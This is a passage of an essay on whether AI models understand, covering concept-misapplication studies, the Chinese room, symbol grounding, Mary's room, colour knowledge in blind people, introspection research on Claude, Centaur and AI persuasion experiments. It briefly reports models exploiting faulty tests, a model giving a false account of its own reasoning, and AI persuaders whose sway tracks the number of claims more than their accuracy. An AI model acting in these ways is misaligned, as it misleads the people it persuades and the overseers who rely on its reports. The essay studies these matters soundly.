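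Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they misapplied a concept they had defined correctly.

| Task | Wrong answers overall | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Write an example that meets set conditions | 40% | 23% | 62% |
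| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 40% | 29% | 52% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report a score of 0.55 on the first task, where guessing would give 50% wrong answers. The score is easy to misread as a 55% error rate, but it is on a scale where guessing scores 1.

They infer that a model's success on an exam written for people is not good evidence that it understands the subject. But people can also pass such exams without understanding, as Strevens's student did with ramps. In the 1990s the physicist Eric Mazur found that many of his Harvard students could calculate the currents in a complicated circuit but couldn't say what closing a switch would do to the bulbs in a simple one. A definition is an especially weak keystone, because anyone can memorise it.

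Some of the marking is also open to dispute. For instance, experts had to judge whether Reddit posts showed particular psychological biases, and a model could reasonably disagree with them. Such disagreement can't explain the failures in game theory, where a program could check many of the answers.

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so we can't infer from these error rates how often the strongest models of late 2026 misapply a concept they can define. The closest recent evidence concerns a different gap. According to *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), models that can produce valid mathematics often accept an argument with missing or misordered steps when its final answer is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 did better, which suggests developers can narrow this gap.

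Future tests would be more informative if they reported the two abilities separately. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) does this for questions about people's beliefs and feelings. It measures how much more accurate a model is at naming a mental state than at using it, for example to predict what someone will do. A gap of zero could mean that the model is good at both or bad at both.

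### Freeborn's fractured understanding

Freeborn tries to explain why networks can look so capable in one place and so shallow in another. He proposes that a system has *systematic understanding* of some property to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. Part of the system works as an adequate model of the subject.
2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable *bridge principles* connect the terms of the model to the subject, such as the rule that a certain symbol stands for the number 5.
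4. The system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

The modular-addition network fails the second condition before its jump and meets all four afterward. Freeborn makes the second condition more exact with a version of Dennett's test for real patterns. A lookup table fails this test because it grows with every example instead of compressing them. The compression must also capture something stable about the subject, so Freeborn adds that the system should keep giving the right answer when irrelevant details change.

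These conditions are easy to meet. Even a pocket calculator seems to meet them for multiplication. Freeborn could accept this, since he describes his account as deliberately thin and says that understanding comes in degrees. But if he does, we learn little from the fact that a system meets the conditions, and the interesting question is what kind of understanding it has.

For comparison, Freeborn describes an ideal of scientific understanding, in which a few explicit principles explain many different phenomena and derive them from something more basic. His *fractured understanding hypothesis* is that networks often understand real regularities but usually fall short of this ideal, in five ways:

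- *Misaligned variables.* A network's internal quantities don't match the natural variables of the subject. The Othello network's "mine" and "theirs" is a mild case.
- *Patchwork.* Many local rules do the work of a few general ones. Freeborn cites a study which found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics".
- *Sharp boundaries.* The networks he considers build their output from a large number of flat pieces, like a curved roof made of small tiles. A trivial change to the input can push it onto another piece, where a different rule applies.
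- *Proxies.* A network may track something that only goes along with the property in its training data, as in shortcut learning.
- *Tangled factors.* A network may represent several causes mixed together, so that it can't vary or recombine them separately.

Freeborn thinks training makes patchworks likely. Large networks have enough capacity to memorise even random noise, so there are always plenty of patchworks available. Training improves a network in small steps and tends to reach a patchwork before anything more unified. Once the patchwork makes few errors, there is little pressure to replace it. Weight decay supplied that pressure in modular addition, which also has a simple rule to find.

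Freeborn illustrates the importance of choosing the right variables with a program trained on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One version fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky over time. It captured the loops that Mars appears to make, but it contained no orbit. Another version had a much better model of Mars, but Freeborn had given it Kepler's main idea by requiring it to fit an ellipse around the Sun. It found the correct period, 687 days, and an eccentricity (how far an ellipse departs from a circle) of 0.096, close to the true 0.093.

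If Freeborn is right, success in one area is a poor guide to success in another. A correct answer is some evidence for a network's other answers when one rule produces them all, but in a patchwork it is mainly evidence for the patch that produced it.

The hypothesis is hard to refute because it only describes what networks "often" or "typically" do and leaves room for some to become unified. Freeborn doesn't apply it in full to language models. He thinks we would need to ask whether such a model understands language and then, separately, whether that gives it an understanding of the world.

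Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz's 2025 paper *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* grades understanding by the mechanisms found inside a model. At the lowest level, the model connects different forms of the same thing, such as a word and its translations. At the second level, it tracks the state of something and how it changes, as the Othello network does with the board. At the highest level, it replaces memorised facts with a mechanism that generates them, as in modular addition. A model can reach the highest level in one subject and not in another, which Freeborn would also accept.

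In their more recent work, Queloz and Beckmann dispute that a patchwork of mechanisms is a defect, and they object that "fractured" suggests a unity that has been lost. Several mechanisms working in parallel can make a model more robust, because if one fails, others may still produce the right answer. Quick rules of thumb also save effort. But as with a majority vote, the extra mechanisms only help if they make different mistakes.

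### Whether people are less patchy

Human understanding has gaps too. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks. After trying to write step-by-step explanations of how the devices worked, the participants lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. The illusion was stronger for devices than for facts or familiar procedures, so it isn't just general overconfidence.

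People can also use things they can't explain. In 2006 Rebecca Lawson found that many people, including some regular cyclists, made serious mistakes about how a bicycle is put together, such as thinking the chain runs round both wheels. Similarly, Freeborn points out that a physicist doesn't solve Newton's equations to catch a ball, and that her skill would probably fail on the Moon.

Rozenblit and Keil's participants discovered what they didn't understand by trying to explain it. The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested explained concepts well and then misused them, so asking for an explanation would have hidden the problem. Mazur's students were more like the models, which suggests that people and models differ partly in degree.

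Queloz and Beckmann accept that the brain also does many things at once, but think a person's abilities go together more reliably than a model's. Some of this reliability may come from outside the brain. For example, a physicist can write out her equations, notice that they contradict her intuition, and ask a colleague which is right.

An uneven record therefore doesn't show that a system understands nothing. A model may have a sound mechanism for a problem and still get the answer wrong because other mechanisms outweighed it. An impressive result also doesn't show that the model would do well on the next problem. If a language model proves one hard theorem and fails at an easier one, we can't tell from those results alone whether the proof was luck or the failure was a slip.

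## Knowing what words refer to

A person can know what "ice floats" means without knowing why ice floats. A child who has watched ice cubes bob in a drink knows what the sentence is about and how to check it, even if she has never heard of density. Someone who speaks no Hungarian knows less than the child does if a trustworthy friend tells him only that the sentence "A jég úszik a vízen" is true. He knows the sentence is true, but not that it means ice floats on water. Some philosophers think AI systems are in this position with every sentence they produce.

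### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, gets a burnt one, and storms out without paying. A program can answer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't mention this. Some researchers concluded that such programs literally understood the stories.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined doing a computer program's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People pass him sheets of Chinese writing, and an English rulebook tells him which shapes to send back in response to the ones he receives. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and his replies answer the questions as well as a native speaker's would. He still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same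 program has nothing he lacks, so running the program can't be enough for understanding.

Block's lookup machine used one particular method of producing answers, but Searle's argument is meant to cover every possible program, including a language model. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of lecture notes, gives his later version of the argument in premises:

1. Programs are formal, meaning that their rules apply to symbols because of their shapes.
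2. Minds have contents. For example, a thought about hamburgers is about hamburgers.
3. Form alone is not enough for content.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which the room is supposed to make obvious. A more general reason to believe it is that the same formal rules can have many interpretations. Here are four rules for combining two symbols, with two ways of reading them.

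| Rule | As addition | As multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| A ∘ A = A | even + even = even | positive × positive = positive |
| A ∘ B = B | even + odd = odd | positive × negative = negative |
| B ∘ A = B | odd + even = odd | negative × positive = negative |
| B ∘ B = A | odd + odd = even | negative × negative = positive |

Someone could follow these rules perfectly without knowing whether B stands for odd numbers or negative ones, and nothing in the rules settles it.

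Searle regards the brain as a machine that thinks, and he allows that people might build another one out of different materials. He claims that such a machine would think because of its physical powers, and not just because it ran the right program.

### The systems and robot replies

The most common objection is that Searle is only one part of the system. He does the work of a computer's processor, and the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know which squiggle refers to hamburgers.

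This answer assumes that Searle must understand anything a part of him understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes several reasons to doubt this. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve equations that help us catch a ball, though most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. David Cole imagines someone asking the room, in Chinese, what it had for breakfast. The answer wouldn't describe Searle's breakfast, so memorising the rules might create a second mind in his head instead of teaching the first one Chinese. Searle thinks his critics assume what they need to prove, because their only evidence for the second mind is that the answers are good.

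Searle is right about that, but his argument relies on an intuition about a situation that nobody can picture accurately. Running a large language model by hand could take him tens of thousands of years for each piece of text. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare him to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. The moving magnet does produce such waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see them.

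Other critics accepted that a program in a box understands nothing, but thought the computer could understand if it were put in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle answered that the camera would only send him more symbols, and he wouldn't know they came from a camera. He also noted that these critics had given up the claim he was attacking, because they added causal connections with the world to the program. Jerry Fodor agreed that the program alone wasn't enough, but thought Searle had only shown that a man shuffling paper is the wrong kind of connection, not that every kind would fail. If Fodor is right, we need to know which connections would be enough.

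### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem*. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words, never to an actual horse or hamburger. Harnad wanted to know how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) contrasts such a system with a book, whose words mean something only to its readers.

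Harnad's solution was to connect some basic words to the senses. A system that could recognise horses and stripes by sight could then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) object that this only connects words to sensory states, and doesn't explain what makes those states about horses. They argue that neural networks face the same problem, even though the networks calculate with lists of numbers instead of symbols.

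Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in 2020. In their story, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself, though it has never seen the things on land that they describe. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail if asked how to build a coconut catapult.

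The story includes a prediction that the octopus's answers will go wrong and a claim that its messages would mean nothing to it even if its answers were always right. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt the prediction, because language models often give plausible answers to such questions. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because these models have read a great deal about catapults, while the octopus has read only two people's messages. The prediction matters more for discovery than the claim about meaning, because scientists could use answers that never went wrong whether or not the octopus meant anything by them.

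### How a model's words might refer

Defenders of language models can argue that words get much of their meaning from their relations to other words. The meaning of "bachelor" depends partly on "unmarried", and the meaning of "and" seems to be just its role in reasoning. Patterns in text also reflect the structure of what the text describes. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had been trained only on text, some colour names with the amounts of red, green and blue light in each colour. GPT-3 then did well at giving the amounts for other colour names.

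But matching structure is not enough for reference. A complete table of the distances between a country's cities is enough to draw a map of them, but the map's mirror image fits the table equally well, so the table doesn't determine which side is east. Adding the sentence "the sun rises in the east" only connects "east" to other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that structure can contribute to grounding, but think something else has to connect it to the right things.

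That connection might run through other people. Few of us have been near enriched uranium, but we can talk about it because we learned the word from others, whose use of it goes back to people who have handled the material. Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because other speakers could tell them apart. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's words are connected to things through other speakers in the same way.

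Critics can reply that people borrow words like "uranium" after learning others, such as "heavy", more directly, while a model trained only on text has to borrow them all. Being part of the chain also can't be enough to refer to something. A tape recorder that plays back "uranium" is connected to uranium through the speaker, but nobody thinks the recorder is talking about it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also require that a representation can be wrong, which excludes the recorder. On the view they adopt, this depends on a history of selection or learning. For example, evolution selected certain brain cells for detecting edges in what we see, so a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene. Learning to predict text doesn't obviously provide the right kind of standard, because a correct prediction can be false of the world, as "cheese" is in a story about a Moon made of cheese.

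But developers usually train models further, and people may score the models' answers partly on whether they are true. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives the model the function of producing true statements, so a false statement counts as an error about the world.

A problem with this argument is that people can only reward what they believe is true, so they reward a convincing falsehood as much as a truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that something can have a function and perform it badly, as when a prey animal keeps reacting to predators that aren't there, but that doesn't settle whether the model's function is to be accurate or to convince the people scoring it. The case for grounding is stronger when the reward depends on the facts themselves, for instance on whether a measured melting point matches the model's prediction, because then there is no scorer to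 convince. The model could still exploit a faulty test.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that models understand anything, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that it does. The brain cells that represent edges, for example, don't understand them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that Searle also required an awareness of understanding.

### Cameras, robots and tools

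Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that processing pictures or controlling a robot is neither necessary nor sufficient to ground a model's words, though many people assume that either is enough. CLIP, an OpenAI model, learned to match pictures with captions, but this only connected one kind of data to another. In the SayCan project, a language model broke down requests like "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so controlling the robot did nothing to ground the model's words.

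In 2020, Felix Hill and colleagues trained an agent in a virtual room, where it looked at unfamiliar objects and was told their names in sentences such as "This is a dax". They then moved the objects around, told the agent to pick up a dax, and rewarded it if it succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's words refer to objects, at least in its virtual world.

On this view, giving a language model access to laboratory instruments helps most if the measurements can correct it. A model that predicts a reading, requests the measurement and revises its prediction has a connection to the world that the octopus lacked. Searle would say the readings are just more symbols. But the signals from our eyes are only electrical pulses, and he doesn't specify which physical powers of the brain give them meaning.

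### Mathematics and the laboratory

A lack of grounding should matter least in mathematics, because people have no physical contact with numbers either. If reference requires a causal connection with the object, human mathematicians' words for numbers don't refer. If it only requires using the words according to the right rules, a model can do that too. People may get their first grasp of numbers from counting fingers and apples, but nobody learned about the number systems in the unit-distance proof that way.

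The ambiguity that supports Searle's third premise can be useful in mathematics. The rules for A and B imply that combining either symbol with itself gives A. Someone who proves this without knowing what the symbols stand for has proved both that two odd numbers or two even numbers have an even sum and that two numbers with the same sign have a positive product. David Hilbert reportedly said that geometry should work equally well with tables, chairs and beer mugs in place of points, lines and planes. Someone still needs to know what the symbols refer to in order to check that a formal statement expresses the intended problem, or to apply a theorem to actual planets.

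A laboratory claim has to be about particular samples. Robin's finding that ripasudil helps cells clear debris depends on which tube contained ripasudil. If someone had swapped two labels, the report would still have been internally consistent, but the finding would have been about a different drug.

Something like this has happened on a large scale. In the 1960s the geneticist Stanley Gartler found evidence that many cell lines, supposedly from different people and tissues, were really HeLa cells, which come from one woman's cervical tumour. One of these lines was widely used as liver cells. Biologists couldn't have discovered the mistake just by reading more papers about the supposed liver cells. Somebody had to test the cells, as Gartler did by looking at variants of an enzyme.

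The biologists who made this mistake knew what "liver" means, but they lacked a reliable connection between a label and the cells in a dish. People and instruments can provide such connections for an AI system that has none of its own. Le Verrier calculated Neptune's position from other people's observations, and astronomers in Berlin pointed the telescope. Similarly, a model could contribute to a discovery about cells even if its words referred to nothing, as long as someone else connected them to the right cells.

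This division of labour depends on the people in the laboratory noticing problems that don't appear in the records. If a sensor drifts and nobody records it, a model given only the readings may produce an ingenious explanation for a change that never happened.

### Whether language alone could be enough

In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) argue that if AI scientists succeed, this will suggest that scientific reasoning can emerge from systems grounded mainly in language. Many cognitive scientists have assumed that reasoning requires a model of objects and causes, with language added later. Jimenez and colleagues compare this to the assumption that flying machines had to flap their wings. They suggest that language may contain a compressed description of the world that is good enough for many kinds of reasoning.

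The models that predicted neuroscience results better than experts provide some support, since they learned from text and could only have done so well if that text contained a lot of information about brains. But the text contained this information because people had done experiments and written about them, so science can still need sources other than language even when a model learns only from text.

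Jimenez and colleagues also describe Denario, a system of cooperating AI agents that some of the group helped develop. Denario identified the symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity free of "ghosts", a kind of instability. This is theoretical work, close to mathematics, so it is weak evidence about laboratory science. Denario can also run code and analyse datasets, so it does not reason from language alone.

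Success would also not show that reasoning works without a model of the world. The Othello network learned an internal model of the board from lists of moves, and a language model might learn models of other things from text. Success might then mean only that developers don't have to build these models in. Jimenez and colleagues point out that such networks belong to a class that can approximate very general functions. This means that suitable settings of the adjustable numbers exist, but training on text may not find them.

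Researchers could test how much a model can infer from language alone by making a new material, giving the model only the recipe, and asking it to predict the material's properties. They could then give a second copy of the model the recipe and a few measurements. If the second copy did much better, the measurements would have supplied something the first copy couldn't work out from text.

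## Knowing what an experience is like, and understanding people

A language model can learn from text that ripe tomatoes are red and that red is closer to orange than to green. Its words might refer to tomatoes and their colour. But none of this seems to give it experiential understanding, such as knowing what red looks like. Two thought experiments have shaped the debate about such understanding.

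### Mary and the bat

In 1974 Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat. Bats find their way by shrieking and listening for echoes. A zoologist can measure the shrieks and trace the nerves. She can also imagine hanging upside down in an attic, but Nagel thinks this only tells her what it would be like for *her* to behave like a bat. He concluded that nobody yet understands how a physical description could capture experience, not that experience is non-physical.

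Frank Jackson drew the stronger conclusion in 1982. He imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room and studies the world through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's brains when they look at a tomato. Then she leaves the room and sees one. Jackson argued as follows:

1. Before she leaves, Mary knows all the physical facts about colour vision.
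2. When she leaves, she learns a new fact about it, which is what seeing red is like.
3. So some facts about colour vision are not physical.

Jackson later rejected this argument. Most critics attack the second premise. David Lewis held that Mary gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine the experience of red, but doesn't learn a new fact. One objection to Lewis's view is that someone looking at a very specific shade of red knows what it looks like, even if she couldn't picture it or pick it out a minute later.

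Others think Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Lois Lane knows that Superman can fly and would be surprised to hear that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. Similarly, Mary already knew about the property of redness and now has a second way of thinking about it, one she could get only by seeing it. Dennett doubts that she would even be surprised. If someone tried to trick her with a blue banana, he argues, she would notice at once, because she knows exactly how her brain should respond to yellow.

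On Jackson's view, a system without experience would miss some facts. On Lewis's, it would lack some abilities, and on the old-fact view, it would lack a way of thinking about facts it could otherwise know. The loss to science could be small on all three views. In 1982 Jackson believed that experiences have no physical effects. If he was right, a system that missed the facts about what experiences are like could still predict every physical event, including everything people say about red.

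But the story assumes that Mary has a complete physical theory, so it can't show that science doesn't need experience. We need real cases to find out whether someone could work out such a theory without the experience.

### Learning about colour without seeing it

Knut Nordby was a vision scientist who saw only black, white and grey. In *Vision in a Complete Achromat*, he describes how his first teacher put up cards with the vowels printed in red and the consonants in black. He saw no difference until one autumn morning when the classroom lights were on and the vowels turned dark grey. He learned from this that the shade of grey that matches a colour depends on the light.

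At about 14 he looked at a tablecloth through a red plastic bowl and saw its red pattern turn nearly white. He realised that he could use a few coloured filters to identify any colour. The principle is correct, and electronics engineers with ordinary colour-blindness use such filters to read the coloured rings on resistors.

Even so, Nordby writes of his knowledge of physics and physiology that "nothing of this can help me to understand the true nature of colours". He once suspected that he could detect differences of hue in a laboratory instrument, because some hues seemed nearer than others. Two colleagues tested him for a day, and his guesses were no better than chance.

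Nordby is a real-life counterpart to Mary, but he mostly studied vision that relies on rods, the eye's receptors for dim light. His own eyes were an advantage in that work, so his career is weak evidence about whether a colour scientist needs to see colour. His discovery with the red bowl is better evidence, although it was already known.

People born blind provide a broader test. As Marina Bedny explains in a release from the National Eye Institute (2021), a common intuition since John Locke is that they could learn that tomatoes are red but would lack any deeper understanding of colour. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, asked blind and sighted adults three kinds of question:

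- What colour is a certain object, such as a banana or a stop sign?
- How likely is it that two objects of the same kind have the same colour?
- Why is that?

The results were almost the reverse of Locke's intuition. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to be the same colour than two cars. They also gave similar explanations, saying that a banana's colour comes from the kind of thing it is, a stop sign's colour helps drivers recognise it, and a car's colour is up to the buyer. Both groups reasoned the same way about unfamiliar objects. Barratt, reporting the study for the British Psychological Society, thinks the blind participants almost certainly learned this from language.

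Language seems to have passed on the theory better than the individual facts. That is encouraging for a system that learns from text, because the theory is what lets someone reason about new cases.

Language conveys some things better than others. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who have been blind since early life tend to judge red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. Earlier work reviewed in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* found that both groups rank elephants as larger than bears, but only sighted people rank bears as larger than cows.

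All of these people had some kind of experience. Nordby saw shades of grey, and someone born blind knows what sounds and textures are like, so both could compare colour with something they had experienced. A system with no experience at all couldn't do this, and no human case can show how much difference that would make.

### Whether grasping a thought requires consciousness

The philosopher David Bourget thinks experience matters for understanding far more than colour. In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2015), he argues that grasping a thought at a given moment means having a conscious experience with that thought as its content. He gives the example of Jane, who has smoked for fifteen years and knows the risks. When a colleague gets lung cancer, she learns nothing new about those risks, but she finally grasps them and quits.

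On the rival view, which is close to the ability accounts of understanding, grasping a thought means being able to draw the right inferences from it. Bourget objects that every thought has infinitely many consequences, but a brain can infer only finitely many. If the degree of grasp were the fraction of a thought's consequences that someone can infer, everyone would grasp every thought to degree zero.

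Bourget also thinks we can draw inferences from a claim without grasping it. The Sun's volume is 1.412 × 10<sup>18</sup> cubic kilometres, and anyone can infer from this that the Sun is bigger than a house. But most people would feel no difference if the exponent were 19. He concludes that we don't really grasp the number, only the numeral and the rules for using it.

One objection to Bourget's theory is that people often feel they understand when they don't. Bourget answers that his theory is about experiencing the particular thing one is thinking about, not the general feeling of understanding. A second objection is that experiences are sensory and thoughts are not. He replies that there is also something it is like to think, though we may rarely notice it. In *Why Mary Left Her Room*, McSweeney accepts Bourget's arguments against the inferential view and describes grasping as matching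 what we think with what we experience.

But a vivid experience can be wrong. The Sun has about 1.3 million times the Earth's volume, and Bourget says it helps to picture the Sun as a basketball and the Earth as an apple seed. A basketball is 24 cm across, so the Earth should be 2.2 mm across, about the size of a large mustard seed. An apple seed has several times that volume. Bourget allows that such a grasp is vague, but the picture feels just as illuminating with the wrong seed, and only a calculation reveals the mistake.

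Charity appeals raise a similar problem. Bourget suggests that a photograph of one hungry child moves us more than statistics about millions because we can grasp what it shows. In 2007 Deborah Small and colleagues found that people gave less to one hungry girl when they also read statistics about hunger. If the photograph worked only by helping people appreciate the problem of hunger, more information about its scale shouldn't have made them give less.

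If Bourget is right and AI systems have no experiences, then they don't grasp anything. They might still make discoveries, since mathematicians prove theorems about large numbers and four-dimensional shapes, which Bourget thinks people can't fully grasp. Mathematicians rely on symbols and rules in these cases, and a system without experience would have to do so in every case. Jane's case suggests that such a system might have more trouble acting on what it knows.

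### Whether AI systems have experiences

Nobody knows whether AI systems lack conscious experience. Some of the strongest evidence that they might have it relies on *global workspace theory*. According to this theory, many specialised processes in the brain work outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can use.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in Claude's internal numbers would affect its tendency to produce that word, then or later, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. This let them list the words that Claude was ready to say at any moment, whether or not it said them. When they asked Claude to count to five and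 introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

Claude also used these internal representations to reason. Anthropic explains that once the representation of "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the representations, Claude still spoke fluently but could no longer do its more complex reasoning.

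This is evidence about *access*, meaning which information a system can report and reason with. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any feeling goes with it. They also point out that signals in the brain travel back and forth in loops, while in Claude they pass through the network in one direction each time it produces a piece of text. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain, note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the Gurnee report changed partly in response to their questions.

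In 2025, Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, inserted the representation of a concept into Claude's internal numbers and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This suggests models have some real but unreliable access to their own states.

The evidence on the other side is mostly indirect. Models learn from text in which people often describe their feelings, so when a model outputs "I am sad", it may only be continuing the pattern. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added two numbers was false, so a model's reports about itself can be wrong even on simple matters. According to a rival theory, *integrated information theory*, experience depends on the physical structure of the hardware, and ordinary computers have almost no experience whatever program they run. Anil Seth and others think experience depends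 on being alive.

In 2025 a large collaboration published experiments on people that tested global workspace theory against integrated information theory, and the results contradicted important predictions of both. The link between a workspace and feeling is therefore uncertain even in people, which limits what we can infer about feeling from finding a workspace in Claude.

### Making sense of what people do

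People mostly want to understand one another's reasons rather than their sensations. In 1894 the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey wrote that we explain nature but understand the life of the mind. This contrast underlies the idea of interpretive understanding, or *Verstehen*.

The sociologist Max Weber gave the example of a man chopping wood, who may be earning a wage, stocking up for his own stove or working off a fit of rage. Someone who could predict every stroke of the axe might still not know why he was chopping. Weber thought an interpretation had to be plausible and also agree with what people actually do.

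The philosopher R. G. Collingwood argued that historical events have an outside and an inside. When Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon, the outside was an army crossing a small river, and the inside was his decision to defy the law of the Republic. To understand that decision, a historian has to think through Caesar's situation for herself and see why crossing seemed the thing to do. Collingwood called this *re-enactment*.

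Understanding people may not require experience. Weber said that one need not be Caesar to understand Caesar. Collingwood thought that historians can re-enact only thoughts, not sensations or feelings. A system that could reason from Caesar's aims and beliefs to his decision would therefore do most of what Collingwood asks of a historian. Dilthey put more weight on reliving what another person went through, which a system without experience could not do.

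The sociologist Theodore Abel argued in 1948 that interpretive understanding, or Verstehen, only produces guesses. In his example, a man gets up from his desk on a cold day, chops wood and lights a fire, and his neighbour concludes that he felt cold. The neighbour is applying a rule from his own life, that cold people seek warmth, and it might be wrong this time. If Abel is right, a machine with another source of good guesses would lose nothing by lacking such experience. Defenders of Verstehen can reply that the guess is about the man's reason, so whoever makes it must know what acting for a reason is. That seems correct, but it doesn't follow that they must have felt cold.

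### Predicting ten million choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, an attempt to predict human behaviour without first choosing a theory of it. The researchers took Llama, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on text versions of 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices. The experiments covered memory, gambling, learning and other subjects.

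They tested Centaur on people whose choices it hadn't seen, and scored it by the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that it gave to each person's actual choice. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for the individual experiments. These correspond to typical probabilities of

$$e^{-0.44}\approx 64\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{-0.56}\approx 57\%.$$

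Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. Its training data included an experiment about spaceships looking for treasure, and it still predicted people well when the same task was about magic carpets.

Binz and colleagues then used Centaur to improve a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts liked them, and some experts were more reliable than others. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people pick the product that more experts like and follow the best expert only to break a tie. This strategy explained the choices better than the original study's theories, but not as well as Centaur did.

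The team looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly but this rule got wrong. In each one, people had picked the product that fewer experts liked, because a more reliable expert liked it. So they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the new model fitted the data as well as Centaur did. The two strategies also make sense as reasons, because a shopper might well care both how many experts like a product and how reliable those experts are.

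So Centaur contributed to interpretive understanding, but a person had to find the reason in its predictions. Critics doubt that it works the way people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers reported that it could recall 256 digits after seeing them once, whereas most people can recall about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some of the experiments, and in some cases Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models. It may have been relying on patterns in the sequence of choices instead of on what people were told to do.

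These criticisms matter more for the claim that Centaur is a model of the mind than for its value as a predictor. Binz and colleagues describe Centaur as a step towards a unified theory and say that the next task is to turn it into one.

### Out-persuading champions

Persuading someone seems to require more understanding of them than predicting which button they will press. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for three weeks.

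The debaters moved people by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. They did slightly better afterwards but still lost to the AI.

The AI lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters when it had to write about as briefly and slowly as they did. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and did so better than the number of *accurate* claims.

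In a separate experiment, the AI competed with professional fundraisers for Save the Children. Each participant had £1 and could donate any part of it. The fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI raised it by about 21p. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from supplying more information faster, which is speed rather than quality in Bostrom's sense. These results don't suggest that it knew people's minds better than the debaters did. Tying with champion debaters is still impressive, but the tie may reflect what moves people in a short typed conversation as much as the AI's insight. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

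### What history, psychology and ethics might lose

Better prediction helps historians less than it helps psychologists. Historians already know that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, but they disagree about why. To test how well a system understands someone's reasons, they could give it everything a politician wrote up to a certain date, hold back the later private letters, and ask it to predict the reasons given in those letters. If Collingwood is right about re-enactment, a system's lack of experience should matter little in histories of strategy or law. It might matter more in a history of mourning, where a historian has to judge whether a phrase in a letter expresses grief or politeness.

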